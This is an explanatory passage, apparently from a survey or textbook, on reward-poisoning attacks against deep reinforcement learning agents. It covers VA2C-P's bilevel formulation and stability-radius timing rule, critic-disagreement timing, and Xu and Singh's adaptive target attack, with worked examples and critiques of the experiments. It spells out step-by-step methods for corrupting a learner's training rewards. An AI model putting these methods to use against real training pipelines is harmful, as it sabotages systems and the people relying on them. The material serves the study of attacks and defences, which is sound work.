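### The bilevel problem

Sun and colleagues call their attack VA2C-P, for Vulnerability-Aware Adversarial Critic Poison, and describe it as the first practical one against policy-based deep learners. Let f be the learner's update rule, rₖ the true rewards in rollout k and řₖ the altered ones. The attacker's full problem is to choose all the altered rewards so as to

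minimise Σₖ L(πₖ₊₁)

subject to πₖ₊₁ = f(πₖ, řₖ), a normalised change of at most ε in each rollout, and changes in at most C of the K rollouts.

For an untargeted attack, the loss L is the policy's true expected return. For a targeted attack, it is the distance between the policy and π†. The problem is bilevel, meaning that one optimisation is nested inside another. f searches for the policy that scores best on the rewards the learner received, and the attacker searches for rewards that make the resulting policy bad.

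The attacker cannot solve this directly without the future rollouts, and choosing the best C of them is also a combinatorial problem, of a type that is NP-hard in general. Sun and colleagues therefore split the task in two. One part picks the updates to attack, using an estimate of how far the available poison would move the policy, an idea they formalise as the stability radius. The other part decides what to do to a given rollout, and it looks no further than the next policy:

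minimise L(πₖ₊₁) subject to πₖ₊₁ = f(πₖ, řₖ) and a normalised change of at most ε.

In the two-action example, the best answer to this smaller problem at ε = 1.41 is the last row of the table.

### An honest critic for a dishonest purpose

The untargeted attacker has to know how badly the next policy would do under the true rewards, but all its data come from the current policy. The standard solution is importance sampling, which reweights each recorded episode by how much more or less likely the new policy would be to produce it. This weight is a product of one ratio per step, so it can become very large. If the new policy made each action in a 200-step episode just 1.1 times as likely, the weight would be about 190 million.

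Sun and colleagues use the ratio for one step at a time, and subtract a baseline from the return. The attacker minimises the average over the rollout of

π′(aₜ | sₜ)/π(aₜ | sₜ) × (Gₜ − Ṽ(sₜ)),

where π is the current policy, π′ the policy after the poisoned update, and Gₜ the return computed from true rewards. Ṽ is the adversarial critic, a value network that the attacker trains on the true rewards. The learner's own critic would be a poor substitute, since it has been learning from poisoned ones.

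For the poisoned update that takes P(A) to 0.38, the ratio is 0.755 for A and 1.245 for B, Ṽ is 0.5, and the average is −0.12. This exactly matches the fall in true expected reward, from 0.50 to 0.38, because the example has only one state. In a longer task, single-step ratios don't account for the new policy visiting different states, so the estimate becomes less reliable the further the update moves the policy. Apart from the baseline's source, this average is the same unclipped objective that PPO starts from, so the attacker is trying to lower the quantity that a PPO learner with unpoisoned rewards tries to raise.

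A later attack uses the same separation in federated learning, where several agents train a shared policy through a server. The malicious agent in *Local Environment Poisoning Attacks on Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2023) sends the server a public critic trained on poisoned rewards. It also keeps a private critic trained on the true rewards, which it uses to decide how to poison them.

### Differentiating through the learner

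The attacker needs to know how each reward affects the attacker's objective. By the chain rule, this effect is the reward's effect on the learner's new parameters times the effect of those parameters on the objective. For plain policy gradient, the first factor is the learning rate times the bracket in the regrouped formula above, so the attacker can compute it in closed form.

Reward designers use the same calculation to help an agent learn. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) passes gradients through a policy update to learn an additional reward that improves the agent's performance on its real task. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) points out that such rules need ∇ log π, so they apply only to policy-gradient learners.

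PPO has no such closed form, because its update is the outcome of many small steps on a clipped objective. Sun and colleagues estimate the effect of each reward by finite differences instead:

1. The attacker copies the learner's parameters, runs the learner's update on the true rewards and computes the objective for the resulting policy.
2. It adds a small amount to a single reward, runs the whole update again from the same starting parameters, and divides the change in the objective by the amount added.
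3. It does this for every reward in the rollout, which gives a full gradient.
4. It moves all the rewards a short way in the direction that lowers the objective. If the total change now exceeds ε, it scales the change back to the limit. This is projected gradient descent.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4, starting from the altered rewards, until the objective stops improving or it reaches a set number of rounds.

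A black-box attacker, as Sun and colleagues define it, cannot copy the learner's parameters. It instead trains an imitation of the learner with the same algorithm on the same data and runs the simulated updates on the imitation, hoping that what harms the imitation also harms the original.

Step 2 takes the most computation because it needs one simulated update per reward. In the tests on A2C, each rollout had 80 rewards, so a single round needed 81 simulated updates, including one to evaluate the result. The PPO learners updated after every episode. For a 200-step episode and ten rounds, the attacker would run about 2,000 simulated updates to poison one real update. Even with a small budget C, the attacker works out the poison for each rollout before deciding whether to use it, and stops only when the budget has run out. Sun and colleagues acknowledge the high computational burden. Finite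 differences are also less reliable with PPO, because it shuffles its data into random mini-batches. Unless the attacker fixes the shuffling across its simulations, the randomness can hide the effect of a small change to one reward. Even with fixed shuffling, the real learner may shuffle differently.

The search finds more damaging poison than random changes do. To test this half of the method separately, Sun and colleagues ran a version that picked its C rollouts at random but altered them as described. It lowered the learners' reward more than an attacker who changed the rewards in a random direction with the same power. The random attacker is a weak baseline, though, because in a rollout with 80 rewards, a uniformly random direction has only about 9% of its length, on average, along the most damaging direction, and half the time it points the wrong way. This could explain much of why random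 poison did little harm, which Sun and colleagues attributed to the environment's uncertainty. Comparing the search with a simple rule, such as reversing the sign of every reward, would have been a harder test.

### What changes with a target policy

The targeted version keeps the simulated updates and the projection but replaces the estimated return with the distance to π†. The attacker can compute that distance from the two policies' action probabilities, so it needs neither importance weights nor a critic. Sun and colleagues leave the choice of distance open but mention one option, the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

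If the target policy in the two-action example always chooses B, both versions of the attack produce the same poison, because B is also the worse action. If the target is A, the attacker would raise A's reward above what the environment gives. In a task with many states, the attacker can measure the distance only at states it has data for, so the greedy attack does little to lead the learner to other states.

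### The cost of looking one update ahead

Each greedy choice stays within the limit for its own rollout, so a series of greedy choices is always a feasible solution to the full problem. Sun and colleagues prove this for deterministic environments and a budget that covers every update. They also show that the series may not be optimal. For it to be optimal, the change in the current rewards that most harms the next policy must also align with the change that most harms later policies, which is not guaranteed. The attacker can check this condition only after the later rollouts have arrived.

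A poisoned update also changes the data the agent collects next, which may help the attacker. After the poisoned update to P(A) = 0.38, the chance that the next four samples contain no A is 15%, compared with 2% after a clean update. If all four are B, their true rewards are all 0, and a learner without a baseline does not change its policy, even though A is still the better action. Chung and colleagues describe the general pattern as a vicious cycle, in which a bad update worsens the policy and the worse policy collects data that leads to more bad updates.

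The new data can also undo the attack. When P(A) is 0.38, one unpoisoned update along the exact gradient raises it back to 0.49. An attacker who can poison only C of the K updates must expect such recovery between attacks, but the greedy objective does not account for it.

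## Choosing which rollouts to poison

An attacker who can poison only 100 of a learner's 1,000 updates has to choose which 100. VA2C-P estimates how far the available poison would move the policy at each update, and attacks the updates where this estimate is largest.

### The stability radius

The same poison can have very different effects at different points in training. In the two-action example, P(A) starts at 0.50 and a clean update raises it to 0.62. To lower that result by 0.1, the attacker must subtract 0.41 from each of A's rewards and add 0.41 to each of B's, which is a poison power ε of 0.41. Suppose the learner has instead trained until P(A) is 0.95, and its next batch contains four samples of A, the most likely outcome. Lowering the result of this update by 0.1 takes an ε of 12.7, about 31 times as much, because the gradient of log P(A) is a tenth of its earlier size and the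 softmax is flatter near 1.

Sun and colleagues call this threshold the stability radius of the update. Let π′ be the policy that the learner would reach from the clean rollout and π̌′ the policy it reaches from the poisoned one. The δ-stability radius is the smallest ε at which some poison within the limit makes

maxₛ d(π′(·|s), π̌′(·|s)) > δ,

where d is a distance between the two policies' action probabilities in state s. The radius depends on the learning algorithm, the current policy, the particular rollout and the kind of data the attacker alters. An update has one radius for changes to its rewards and another for changes to its observations.

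Below the radius, the poison can do only limited damage. Take d to be the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the action probabilities. The loss of true expected return then satisfies

η(π′) − η(π̌′) ≤ 4δ²γ A_max/(1 − γ)² + 2δ Σₛ g(s) maxₐ |A(s, a)|.

- η is the expected discounted return under the true rewards, so the left-hand side is what the poison costs the learner.
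- A(s, a) is the advantage of an action under the clean policy π′, and A_max is the largest absolute advantage in any state.
- g(s) is the discounted number of visits that π′ makes to state s. Over all states it adds up to 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ = 0.99.

The second term covers the reward lost by choosing worse actions in the states that the clean policy visits. The first covers the further reward lost by ending up in different states.

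Sun and colleagues mention only the δ² term in the main text and give the full bound in an appendix. The omitted term can be the larger one when δ is small (below about 0.005 with γ = 0.99). The two-action example has no later states, so γ is effectively 0 and the δ² term vanishes. But poisoning B's rewards to 2 still leaves P(A) at 0.38 instead of 0.62, which lowers the learner's expected reward by 0.24. The full bound on this loss is 0.30.

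For larger policy changes, the bound is too loose to be useful. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1, it can reach 416 times A_max, while a perfect episode of CartPole has a discounted return of about 99.

The bound also guarantees only that poison below the radius cannot do much harm. Poison above the radius may do none, so attacking the least stable updates is a heuristic. Sun and colleagues justify it by assuming that the largest advantage does not change drastically during training, so that a bigger change in the policy allows a bigger loss.

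### From the radius to a rule

Computing the radius exactly would require a search over every possible poison at every power. The attacker instead checks how far the poison moves the policy at the power it has. It simulates the learner's update twice from the same parameters, once with the true rewards and once with the poisoned rewards found by its search, and measures the distance between the two policies. Comparing the poisoned policy with the current one would not work as well, because a clean update also moves the policy.

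This measurement, the policy discrepancy, is an average over the states in the rollout, whereas the definition takes the maximum over all states. The search also looks for poison that lowers the return, which may not be the poison that changes the policy most. A high discrepancy therefore shows that the update is unstable, but an update with a low discrepancy may be unstable too. In particular, the attacker misses any change to the policy in states that the rollout did not visit.

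The attacker keeps a list of the discrepancies from all updates so far, including the current one. If it has already poisoned c rollouts by update k, it poisons the current one when its discrepancy is at or above the

1 − (C − c)/(K − k)

quantile of the list. The fraction is the remaining budget divided by the number of remaining updates, so it is the share of them that the attacker can still afford to poison. Suppose K = 1,000 and C = 100, and at update 200 the attacker has already poisoned 30 rollouts. It has 70 left for 800 updates, or 8.75%, so the threshold is the 91.25th percentile. The current discrepancy has to be among roughly the 18 largest of the 200 seen so far. If the attacker had already used 60 rollouts, the threshold would rise to the 95th percentile, and if it had used only 5, the threshold would fall to about the 88th.

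The rule needs no forecast of future rollouts, but it works best when past discrepancies resemble future ones. If the discrepancy rose at every update, each one would set a new record and the attacker would use its whole budget on the first 100 updates, which are the most stable. If it fell at every update, the attacker would poison the first rollout, because there are no earlier ones to compare it with, and then wait until the last hundred or so, when the threshold drops to the bottom of the list. Those would again be the most stable updates. Real discrepancies are noisier, but the two-action example suggests that they could trend downward as a policy becomes more certain.

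Xu and colleagues object that the attacker has to see the whole training batch before deciding what to change, so VA2C-P fails against a learner that processes each reward as it arrives. To use the method, an attacker must be able to hold back a complete rollout, alter it and then release it.

### Attacking an imitation

The black-box attacker applies the same rule to its imitation of the learner. It updates this imitation after each rollout on the data the learner received, clean or poisoned. The discrepancy therefore measures how much the poison would change the imitation, not the learner.

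The attacker knows which algorithm the learner uses but has to guess any unknown settings, such as the step size. The imitation is also inherently flawed because on-policy algorithms assume that a rollout comes from the policy they are updating, but these rollouts come from the real learner. If the imitation's policy diverges from the learner's, the attacker may misjudge which updates are vulnerable and how to poison them.

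In Sun and colleagues' test, the black-box attack still lowered the learner's reward, but by less than the white-box attack did. Xu and colleagues later used the original code to run the black-box version against a PPO learner on Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot. They trained with ε = 1 for 600 episodes of 1,000 steps. Averaged over ten runs, the learner's reward per episode was 30.07 without poison and 25.49 under VA2C-P, which is 15% lower. Their own attack, which does not require knowledge of the learning algorithm, lowered the reward to 14.75 and ran 52 times faster.

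This comparison covers only one task, and the PPO agent learned it poorly. Xu and colleagues say the highest return on Swimmer is about 120, and they attribute the weak learning to the PPO implementation in Sun and colleagues' code. They state the budget only as "K = 1", which probably means that the attacker could poison every update. If so, the comparison tested how VA2C-P chooses rewards and how much computation it needs, but not how it chooses when to attack.

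### What timing added in the experiments

Sun and colleagues tested the untargeted white-box attack on four policy-gradient learners: vanilla policy gradient (VPG), PPO, A2C and ACKTR, an actor-critic method that approximates the natural gradient. The tasks were CartPole, LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) and control of three simulated robots (Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah). Each policy network had two layers of 64 units. Every learner made 1,000 updates. VPG and PPO updated after each of 1,000 episodes, while A2C and ACKTR updated every 80 steps over 80,000 steps. The results are averages over ten random seeds.

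Each comparison had four conditions:

- no poison
- random poison, which changed the rewards of C randomly chosen rollouts in a random direction
- AC-P, which altered rewards in the same way as VA2C-P but chose its C rollouts at random
- the full VA2C-P attack

The last two conditions differ only in timing, so comparing them shows how much timing matters. VA2C-P lowered the average reward per episode more than AC-P did in almost all cases. In a demonstration with A2C on Hopper, random poison had almost no effect on the agent's behaviour, while VA2C-P with the same budget stopped the agent from hopping forward.

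The paper plots these results but gives no table of numbers, so the direction of the timing effect is clearer than its size. The comparison also doesn't show why the chosen updates were good ones to attack. If the most vulnerable updates come early in training, an attacker might do just as well by poisoning the first C rollouts, without calculating discrepancies. Early damage also has a larger effect on the average reward over training because it lowers the reward in more episodes. Sun and colleagues did not test a fixed early schedule.

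Training was also short for the harder tasks. A2C and ACKTR trained for 80,000 steps here, while Xu and colleagues gave their learners 600,000 steps on the same three robots so that they could converge. Some of the measured damage may therefore be slower learning, which a longer run could repair. The experiments do not show how much damage would remain if training continued without poison.

Sun and colleagues' test on SAC gives no evidence about when to poison, because the attacker poisoned every update. They suggest that an attacker who cannot see which mini-batch the learner draws could alter or insert samples in the learner's replay buffer, but they did not test this.

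### When a large policy change costs little

The timing rule assumes that the updates that change the policy the most also reduce return the most. Evidence from clean training suggests that the two effects are only weakly related.

Schaul and colleagues measured policy change in Atari agents with total variation distance, the same measure used in the bound. Their Pong agent kept changing its preferred action in about 5% of states per update while its performance stayed level. At the average rate they found across games, an agent that makes ten million updates changes its preferred action about a million times in each state. Most of those changes cannot permanently improve or damage the policy.

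Some of this change is useful. Schaul and colleagues removed the random actions that DQN agents normally take to explore, and the agents still learned well in many games. But when they also made the agents act with a copy of the network that was refreshed only every 120,000 frames, which removed most of the churn from the agents' behaviour, performance collapsed in most games. The rapid policy changes had provided much of the exploration. Poison that moves a policy in an arbitrary direction could also add exploration, which may be one reason random poison helped the learner in one of Sun and colleagues' tests. The DQN agents learned Q-values, however, and a policy-gradient learner already explores by sampling its actions.

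Reversing an agent's preference between two almost equally good actions also does little harm, although it is easy for an attacker to do. Schaul and colleagues found much less churn in agents trained with a method that widens the gap between the best action's estimated value and the rest. The second term of the bound accounts for how little harm these reversals do, because it multiplies the policy change by the advantages, but the discrepancy that VA2C-P uses to rank updates does not.

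In other cases small updates can be very harmful. In *Moments Matter*, Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) took simulated robots trained with PPO for 60 million steps each. From each trained agent they made many separate single updates, each with a different mini-batch of clean data, and measured the return of each resulting policy. The first column of numbers shows how widely the returns varied, averaged over ten seeds. The second shows how closely the critic's values after the updates tracked the returns.

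| Task | Standard deviation of return after one update | Correlation between critic's values and returns |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 0.49 |
| HalfCheetah | 265 | 0.74 |
| Hopper | 234 | 0.50 |
| Walker2D | 799 | 0.20 |

The updates from each policy differed only in their mini-batch. Jabs and colleagues did not report how far each update moved the policy, so the table does not rule out that the size of the change was related to the loss. But returns on Walker2D varied by hundreds of points even though PPO's clipping discourages large policy changes.

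An update's effect on return depends on its direction as well as its size. *Cliff Diving* (2022) maps how return varies with a policy's parameters, and finds "cliffs" where a step slightly too far along the policy gradient makes the return collapse. A2C performed significantly worse when it trained from checkpoints facing a cliff than from others. At a checkpoint facing a cliff, an attacker might need only to exaggerate the true rewards to make the learner overstep, while a larger update in another direction might have no effect.

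VA2C-P could avoid the assumption by ranking updates by their predicted loss. This would require no extra simulations, because its search already estimates the true return of both the clean and the poisoned next policy. The prediction would have errors, because it relies on a learned critic and on single-step probability ratios, and the low correlation on Walker2D suggests that a critic can be unreliable there. Sun and colleagues did not compare the two rankings. Their results show that the discrepancy rule usually beats random timing, but a better rule may exist.

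### Timing by critic disagreement

The attack in *When Critics Disagree* (2026) uses a much cheaper signal and chooses single steps instead of whole rollouts. Its victim is a SAC agent that controls a radio transmitter sharing a frequency band with licensed users. The agent sets the transmitter's power and the angles at which a panel of 6 or 16 reflecting elements shifts the signal, and its reward is the data rate. SAC trains two critics, so the attacker can compare their estimates for the current state and action:

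1. It computes the gap |Q₁(s, a) − Q₂(s, a)| and adds it to a list of the latest 200 gaps.
2. If the gap is above the 75th percentile of that list, the step is eligible for attack.
3. At an eligible step, it subtracts a fixed amount from the reward with probability p.

With p = 0.5, the attacker alters roughly 12.5% of all steps. It has to read both critics' outputs at every step, which is more access than VA2C-P's black-box attacker has but less than a full copy of the learner's parameters. It does not simulate updates or need a model of the environment. Because the percentile comes from recent gaps, the threshold adjusts as the critics change. Unlike VA2C-P's rule, the threshold does not depend on how much of a budget remains.

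The rationale is that disagreement among the critics indicates uncertainty, and a false reward has more influence when they are unsure. Increasing the panel from 6 to 16 elements raised the data rate substantially in clean training but less under attack, and subtracting more from the poisoned rewards reduced the rate further. With 6 elements and 1.5 subtracted from each poisoned reward, the attack did more damage than one that altered every second reward or one that acted when the agent was exploring most, mainly early in training. The paper gives these results only as plots, averaged over ten seeds.

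Altering every second reward is a weak baseline, even though it changes about four times as many steps. Xu and colleagues prove that subtracting a constant from rewards at random times, regardless of the agent's actions, cannot make an efficient learner choose a worse policy if all policies have episodes of equal length. The subtraction lowers every policy's total by the same amount, so the policies keep the same ranking. The same reasoning applies to a fixed schedule in the radio task because the task never ends, so altering every second reward mostly adds noise.

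The disagreement rule is different because the gap depends on the state and action. It penalizes the agent for actions on which its critics disagree, which is the reverse of an exploration bonus. This penalty could explain the damage even if the agent is no more vulnerable at some moments than at others. The replay buffer makes this explanation more plausible, because the learner may first train on a false reward thousands of steps after the critics disagreed. Any sensitive moment would have passed by then, but the buffer still links that state and action to a low reward.

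A better control would subtract the same amount at the same number of randomly chosen steps, as AC-P did for VA2C-P. That would show whether choosing steps by disagreement works better than choosing them at random, but it would not separate the two explanations. To separate them, an attacker could penalise the same kinds of actions when the critics agree.

The paper is also unclear about how it measures damage. It describes the plotted quantity as the users' average data rate in some places and as their average reward in others. If the plots show the rewards the agent received, the attack would lower the average by about 0.19 even without affecting the policy, because it subtracts 1.5 at 12.5% of steps.

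## Attacks that need no knowledge of the learner

VA2C-P simulates the learner's updates, so its attacker has to know at least the update rule. Xu and colleagues avoid this simulation with an attacker that chooses an altered reward function R̂ once and keeps it throughout training, as in the fixed attack on the corridor. Whenever the agent takes action a in state s, the attacker adds R̂(s, a) − r to the true reward r, so the agent receives R̂(s, a). The dynamics stay the same, so the agent in effect trains in a different but ordinary environment, which Xu and colleagues call the adversarial MDP.

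A competent learner can find a good policy in many fixed environments, so this attacker only has to build an environment whose best policy is the one it wants the learner to adopt. It doesn't have to predict individual updates, and it doesn't need to know the true reward function if it defines the altered reward as the true reward minus a penalty.

The method also avoids two of VA2C-P's difficulties. It alters each reward as it arrives, so the attacker never has to hold back a rollout. And it works for learners with a replay buffer, because every reward in the buffer comes from the same altered function, as long as the attack began when training did.

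### The argument and its premises

Xu and Singh use this idea to argue that a targeted attack can be both successful and cheap. They measure the distance between two actions on a scale from 0 to 1. For discrete actions the distance is 0 if the actions are the same and 1 if they differ. For continuous actions it is the Euclidean distance divided by the largest distance between any two actions. The argument has three premises:

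1. An efficient learner mostly takes near-optimal actions. With probability at least 1 − p, the average distance between its actions and the optimal ones over T training steps is at most δ, where δ and p are both small.
2. The target policy π† is optimal under the altered rewards.
3. The altered reward for an action differs from the true one by at most Δ times the action's distance from the target action. The reward for the target action itself therefore does not change.

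If the optimal actions are the target actions, the learner's average distance from the target actions is at most δ, except in a share p of runs, where it can't exceed 1. The expected action mismatch M, which is this average distance, is then

M ≤ δ + p.

Each step costs the attacker at most Δ times that step's distance from the target action. Summing over T steps bounds the total perturbation S:

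S ≤ (δ + p)TΔ.

Suppose that training lasts T = 600,000 steps, the largest penalty Δ is 50, and δ + p is 0.1. The total penalty is then at most 3,000,000, or 5 per step on average, which is a tenth of the step bound. The total stays small because the agent learns to avoid the penalised actions, and the attacker doesn't change the reward when it does.

The attacker has to keep altering rewards for as long as the agent explores. An agent that picks at random among three actions on 10% of steps takes a non-target action on about 6.7% of steps, however well it has learned. With a penalty of 3 for each non-target action, the attacker changes the reward by an average of about 0.2 per step until training ends.

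A low mismatch also does not guarantee that the agent has learned the behaviour the attacker cares about, because M averages over the states the agent visits. In Zhang and colleagues' corridor, the target policy differs from the sensible one only in the left-most square, and the agent starts at the other end, so an unattacked agent already agrees with the target policy on almost every step except when it explores.

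### Does the argument assume its conclusion?

Given the second premise, the bound on mismatch is the first premise with "target actions" in place of "optimal actions". The argument therefore does not prove that deep learners adopt target policies. It does add the bound on cost, and it implies that the same attack should work on every learner that satisfies the first premise.

Xu and Singh apply the premise only to a set of environments, defined as those in which efficient learners satisfy it. They separately assume that, for some values of δ and p, their attack always produces an environment in this set. Such values always exist, because any learner satisfies the premise with δ = 1. The assumption is useful only if the values are small, and no theorem shows that they are for deep learners.

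Xu and Singh defend this premise partly on the grounds that learning algorithms are designed to find optimal actions, and that most algorithms usually choose the action that currently looks best. But an algorithm can earn a near-optimal return without taking the same actions as a particular optimal policy. In Xu and Singh's experiments, some target policies were "expert" policies, which performed as well as the best policy an efficient learner could find. If the premise held in the original environments and each had only one optimal policy, unattacked learners should have ended up close to these experts. Their average mismatch with the expert was 0.33 on Acrobot (swinging up a two-link arm), 0.44 on CartPole and 0.52 on Hopper. CartPole has only two actions, so choosing at random would give a mismatch of 0.5.

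The learners may not have become good enough. Another possible reason is that many policies tie in CartPole, since every action earns the same +1 reward and many policies can balance the pole for 500 steps. The attack removes such ties by giving one action in each state a higher immediate reward than the others. Xu and Singh give this as a reason to expect agents to learn the altered environment easily, and the mismatch did fall in every case in the same set of tests. The premise may therefore be more plausible in the altered environment than in the original, but the evidence for it comes from the attacks whose success it is supposed to explain.

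Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues prove a counterpart for no-regret learners in linear MDPs, provided the environment passes their test. Their result also shows why "any efficient learner" is too broad. LSVI-UCB is efficient in linear MDPs, but it resists every low-budget attack when the environment fails the test, for instance because the features cannot represent the penalties. Neural networks can represent many more reward functions, but that doesn't prove they will learn the one the attacker chose.

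### Random timing, action evasion and action inducing

Xu and colleagues first used the adversarial MDP for untargeted attacks, with three ways of altering the rewards.

A random-timing attack changes the reward by a constant at randomly chosen steps, whatever the agent does. If the attacker subtracts Δ at a share F of steps, a policy whose episodes average L steps loses FΔL per episode. The ranking of policies therefore stays the same when all episodes are equally long, as in HalfCheetah. The attack can work when episode lengths differ, but the attacker must alter many steps. CartPole gives +1 per step, so with Δ = 5, dropping the pole early becomes the best policy only if F is above 20%. Adding rewards at random would instead give the agent more reason to keep the pole up.

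In action evasion, the attacker generates a random policy and penalises the agent whenever its action is within a set radius of that policy's action. With discrete actions, this rules out one arbitrary action in each state. Xu and colleagues give the example of a maze in which the agent must choose correctly at several junctions. If there are ten junctions with four directions each, and only one direction at each leads to the exit, the attack has a 94% chance of ruling out at least one direction the agent needs. In an open room, the agent can take another route to avoid the forbidden directions.

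Action inducing is in effect a targeted attack whose target policy the attacker picks at random. It penalises every action outside a given radius of that policy, so the best policy in the altered environment stays close to it. The attack is intended for environments like the open room, where an agent that takes arbitrary actions is unlikely to reach the exit.

For discrete actions, Xu and colleagues prove that both attacks alter at most a fraction δ + p of steps if the learner satisfies their version of the first premise and the penalty is large enough. For continuous actions, the bound is δ/m + p, where m is the smallest distance between an optimal action in the altered environment and the edge of the penalised region. This bound may be useless in practice because, when the true best action is inside the penalised region, the best remaining action is often at the edge, which makes m close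 to zero.

The experiments covered eight environments. Two variants of DQN learned CartPole, LunarLander, Acrobot and MountainCar (driving an underpowered car up a hill). DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO learned to control HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Swimmer. The attacker could alter between 0.5% and 20% of training steps in the main tests, with further limits on the change per step and per episode. Xu and colleagues scored each run by the true return of the best policy the agent had at the end of any epoch, and averaged the scores over ten runs. This measure is demanding for an attacker, because a single good epoch gives the run a high score.

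Action evasion and action inducing lowered this score in most cases, while random timing usually left it close to its level without an attack. Evasion did much more damage than inducing to DDPG on HalfCheetah, but inducing did more to a dueling DQN on MountainCar. On Hopper, the damage depended on the share of steps altered. Without an attack, SAC scored 3,496 and TD3 scored 3,502.

| Learner and attack on Hopper | 0.1% of steps | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
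|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, random timing | 3,468 | 3,414 | 3,355 | 3,492 |
| SAC, action evasion | 3,463 | 3,335 | 2,220 | 55 |
| SAC, action inducing | 3,397 | 3,489 | 2,224 | 2,901 |
| TD3, random timing | 3,580 | 3,524 | 3,482 | 3,021 |
| TD3, action evasion | 3,443 | 2,845 | 159 | 23 |
| TD3, action inducing | 3,452 | 3,072 | 963 | 1,501 |

At 1%, the attacker alters 6,000 of 600,000 rewards by 25 each, so S/T is only 0.25. Evasion ruined TD3 at this level but needed 2% to ruin SAC. Action inducing did less damage at 2% than at 1% with both learners. This may be noise, because its results varied widely between runs at both levels.

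The hard limit makes these results harder to interpret. Once the attacker has used up its steps, the learner trains on true rewards and the environment is no longer fixed, so the adversarial MDP argument does not apply to the rest of training. TD3 may have stopped taking penalised actions before the attacker reached the limit, or the early damage may have lasted through a long period of clean training. Xu and colleagues found that agents on MountainCar rarely took penalised actions after the first few epochs, which fits the first explanation.

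Reversing the sign of every reward makes the worst policy optimal, but it requires altering every step, including those on which the agent behaves as the attacker wants. An attacker limited to altering 1% of steps reaches that limit almost immediately. TD3 still reached 3,157 on Hopper under this attack, and SAC reached 3,521, slightly above its score without an attack. It is therefore important to leave the rewards for desired actions unchanged so that the permitted alterations last longer.

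The attacks failed in a few cases, including a dueling DQN on LunarLander. Xu and colleagues suggest that this learner may not satisfy their assumption about efficient learning. That explanation would fit any failure, so it needs independent evidence. The penalty may instead have been too small to make a bad policy optimal. Relative to the range of average rewards per step, LunarLander's penalty was the smallest of the eight, though HalfCheetah's was nearly as small and evasion worked well there against DDPG. Raising the penalty on LunarLander would have helped separate the two explanations.

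In tests without limits on the number of steps, small penalties had little effect, larger ones did more damage, and beyond some point further increases made little difference. The theory predicts this, because once a penalty is large enough to make the intended policy optimal, increasing it adds little.

Knowing the environment makes action evasion much stronger. In the earlier Swimmer comparison, evasion based on a random policy roughly halved PPO's average reward per episode. When the attacker penalised the actions of a moderately good policy, the reward fell to 7.08, about a quarter of its clean level, and with an expert policy it fell to −2.16. An attacker can obtain such policies only if it has already trained in the environment or can copy an agent that has.

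### The adaptive target attack

Xu and Singh's adaptive target attack replaces the random policy with a chosen one, and the sharp edge of the penalised region with a slope:

R̂(s, a) = R(s, a) − Δ × d(a, π†(s)),

where d is the distance from the target action. With discrete actions, every non-target action costs the agent Δ, as in action inducing. With continuous actions, the penalty grows in proportion to the distance. HalfCheetah has six joint torques, each between −1 and 1. If Δ is 50 and the agent misses the target by 0.5 on every joint, the distance is 0.25 and the penalty is 12.5.

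"Adaptive" here means only that the penalty depends on the agent's action. The attacker doesn't respond to what the agent has learned. At each step, the attacker uses a stored target policy to compute one distance, then subtracts the penalty from the environment's reward.

The penalty has to be large enough to make the target policy optimal. In the altered environment, a policy π has the value V(π) − ΔD(π), where V is its true value and D is the sum of its distances from the target actions over an average episode. The target policy pays no penalty, so it is the unique optimum if

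Δ > (V(π) − V(π†))/D(π)

for every other policy π. Suppose that one policy earns 200 more than the target by departing from it on 100 steps with discrete actions. A penalty above 2 is enough to make it worse than the target. If another policy earns 50 more by departing just once, the penalty has to exceed 50. The required penalty therefore depends on the most profitable departure for its size, which may be a single action. An attacker who doesn't know the environment cannot calculate this threshold and has to guess it or set the penalty high.

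Among fixed reward changes that satisfy the third premise with the same Δ, the adaptive target attack gives the target policy the largest margin in value over the best other policy. None of these changes can alter the target policy's value or lower any other policy's value by more than ΔD(π), the amount by which this attack lowers it. So no other attack of this kind can make the target policy optimal with a smaller Δ. *Universal Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Singh, 2025), the journal version of the work, likewise describes the attack as needing the smallest change per step within the framework.

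An attack outside the framework can need a much smaller change to the reward at each step. In Zhang and colleagues' corridor, an agent that bumps into the wall forever has a value of −0.1/(1 − 0.9) = −1, while leaving the left-most square and walking to the goal is worth 0.385. An attacker who only penalises leaving therefore needs a penalty above 1.385. Zhang and colleagues' fixed attack is certain to succeed above 0.132, about a tenth of that, because it also raises the reward for each bump and those small bonuses add up. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that, for action inducing, rewarding target actions allows a smaller step bound but requires the attacker to alter many more steps.

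Rewarding target actions can also favor the wrong policy when episode lengths vary. Xu and Singh compare their method with a "greedy" attack that adds Δ for each target action and subtracts Δ for every other action. Suppose the target policy on CartPole drops the pole after 10 steps, while another policy balances it for 500 steps and takes the target action on 300 of them. Under the greedy attack, the target policy earns 10 + 10Δ and the balancing policy earns 500 + 100Δ, so no value of Δ makes the target policy better. Under the adaptive target attack, the target policy earns 10 and the balancing policy earns 500 − 200Δ, so the target policy is better once Δ is above 2.45.

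Even when the greedy attack produces the target behaviour, it uses up its budget quickly. In one test on MountainCar, Xu and Singh set Δ to 3 and limited S/T to 0.3. The greedy attack changes the reward by 3 at every step, so it can last for only the first 10% of training. The adaptive target attack can last for the whole run if the mismatch averages 0.1 or less.

When the greedy attack stops, the agent finds out that the rewards for target actions were inflated as soon as it takes those actions again. When the adaptive target attack stops, the rewards for target actions stay the same, so the agent can discover the change only by trying actions it has learned to avoid. In Xu and Singh's training logs, the mismatch stayed low for a long time under the adaptive attack and at most rose slowly late in training, while under the greedy attack it began to rise much sooner.

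A step-shaped penalty has a different weakness. In this "neighbourhood" attack for continuous actions, the attack subtracts the full Δ from the reward whenever the agent's action is farther than some radius from the target, and nothing otherwise. If the radius is large, the agent can avoid the penalty with actions quite far from the target, but if it is small, the agent may never find the unpenalised region. On HalfCheetah, only about one in 900 uniformly random actions falls within 0.1 of a target action near the centre of the range. All the others bring the same penalty, so the agent cannot learn from them which way to move. With the sloped penalty, any step towards the target raises the reward. Xu and Singh found that the step-shaped attack produced a higher mismatch at a higher attack cost for the radii they tried.

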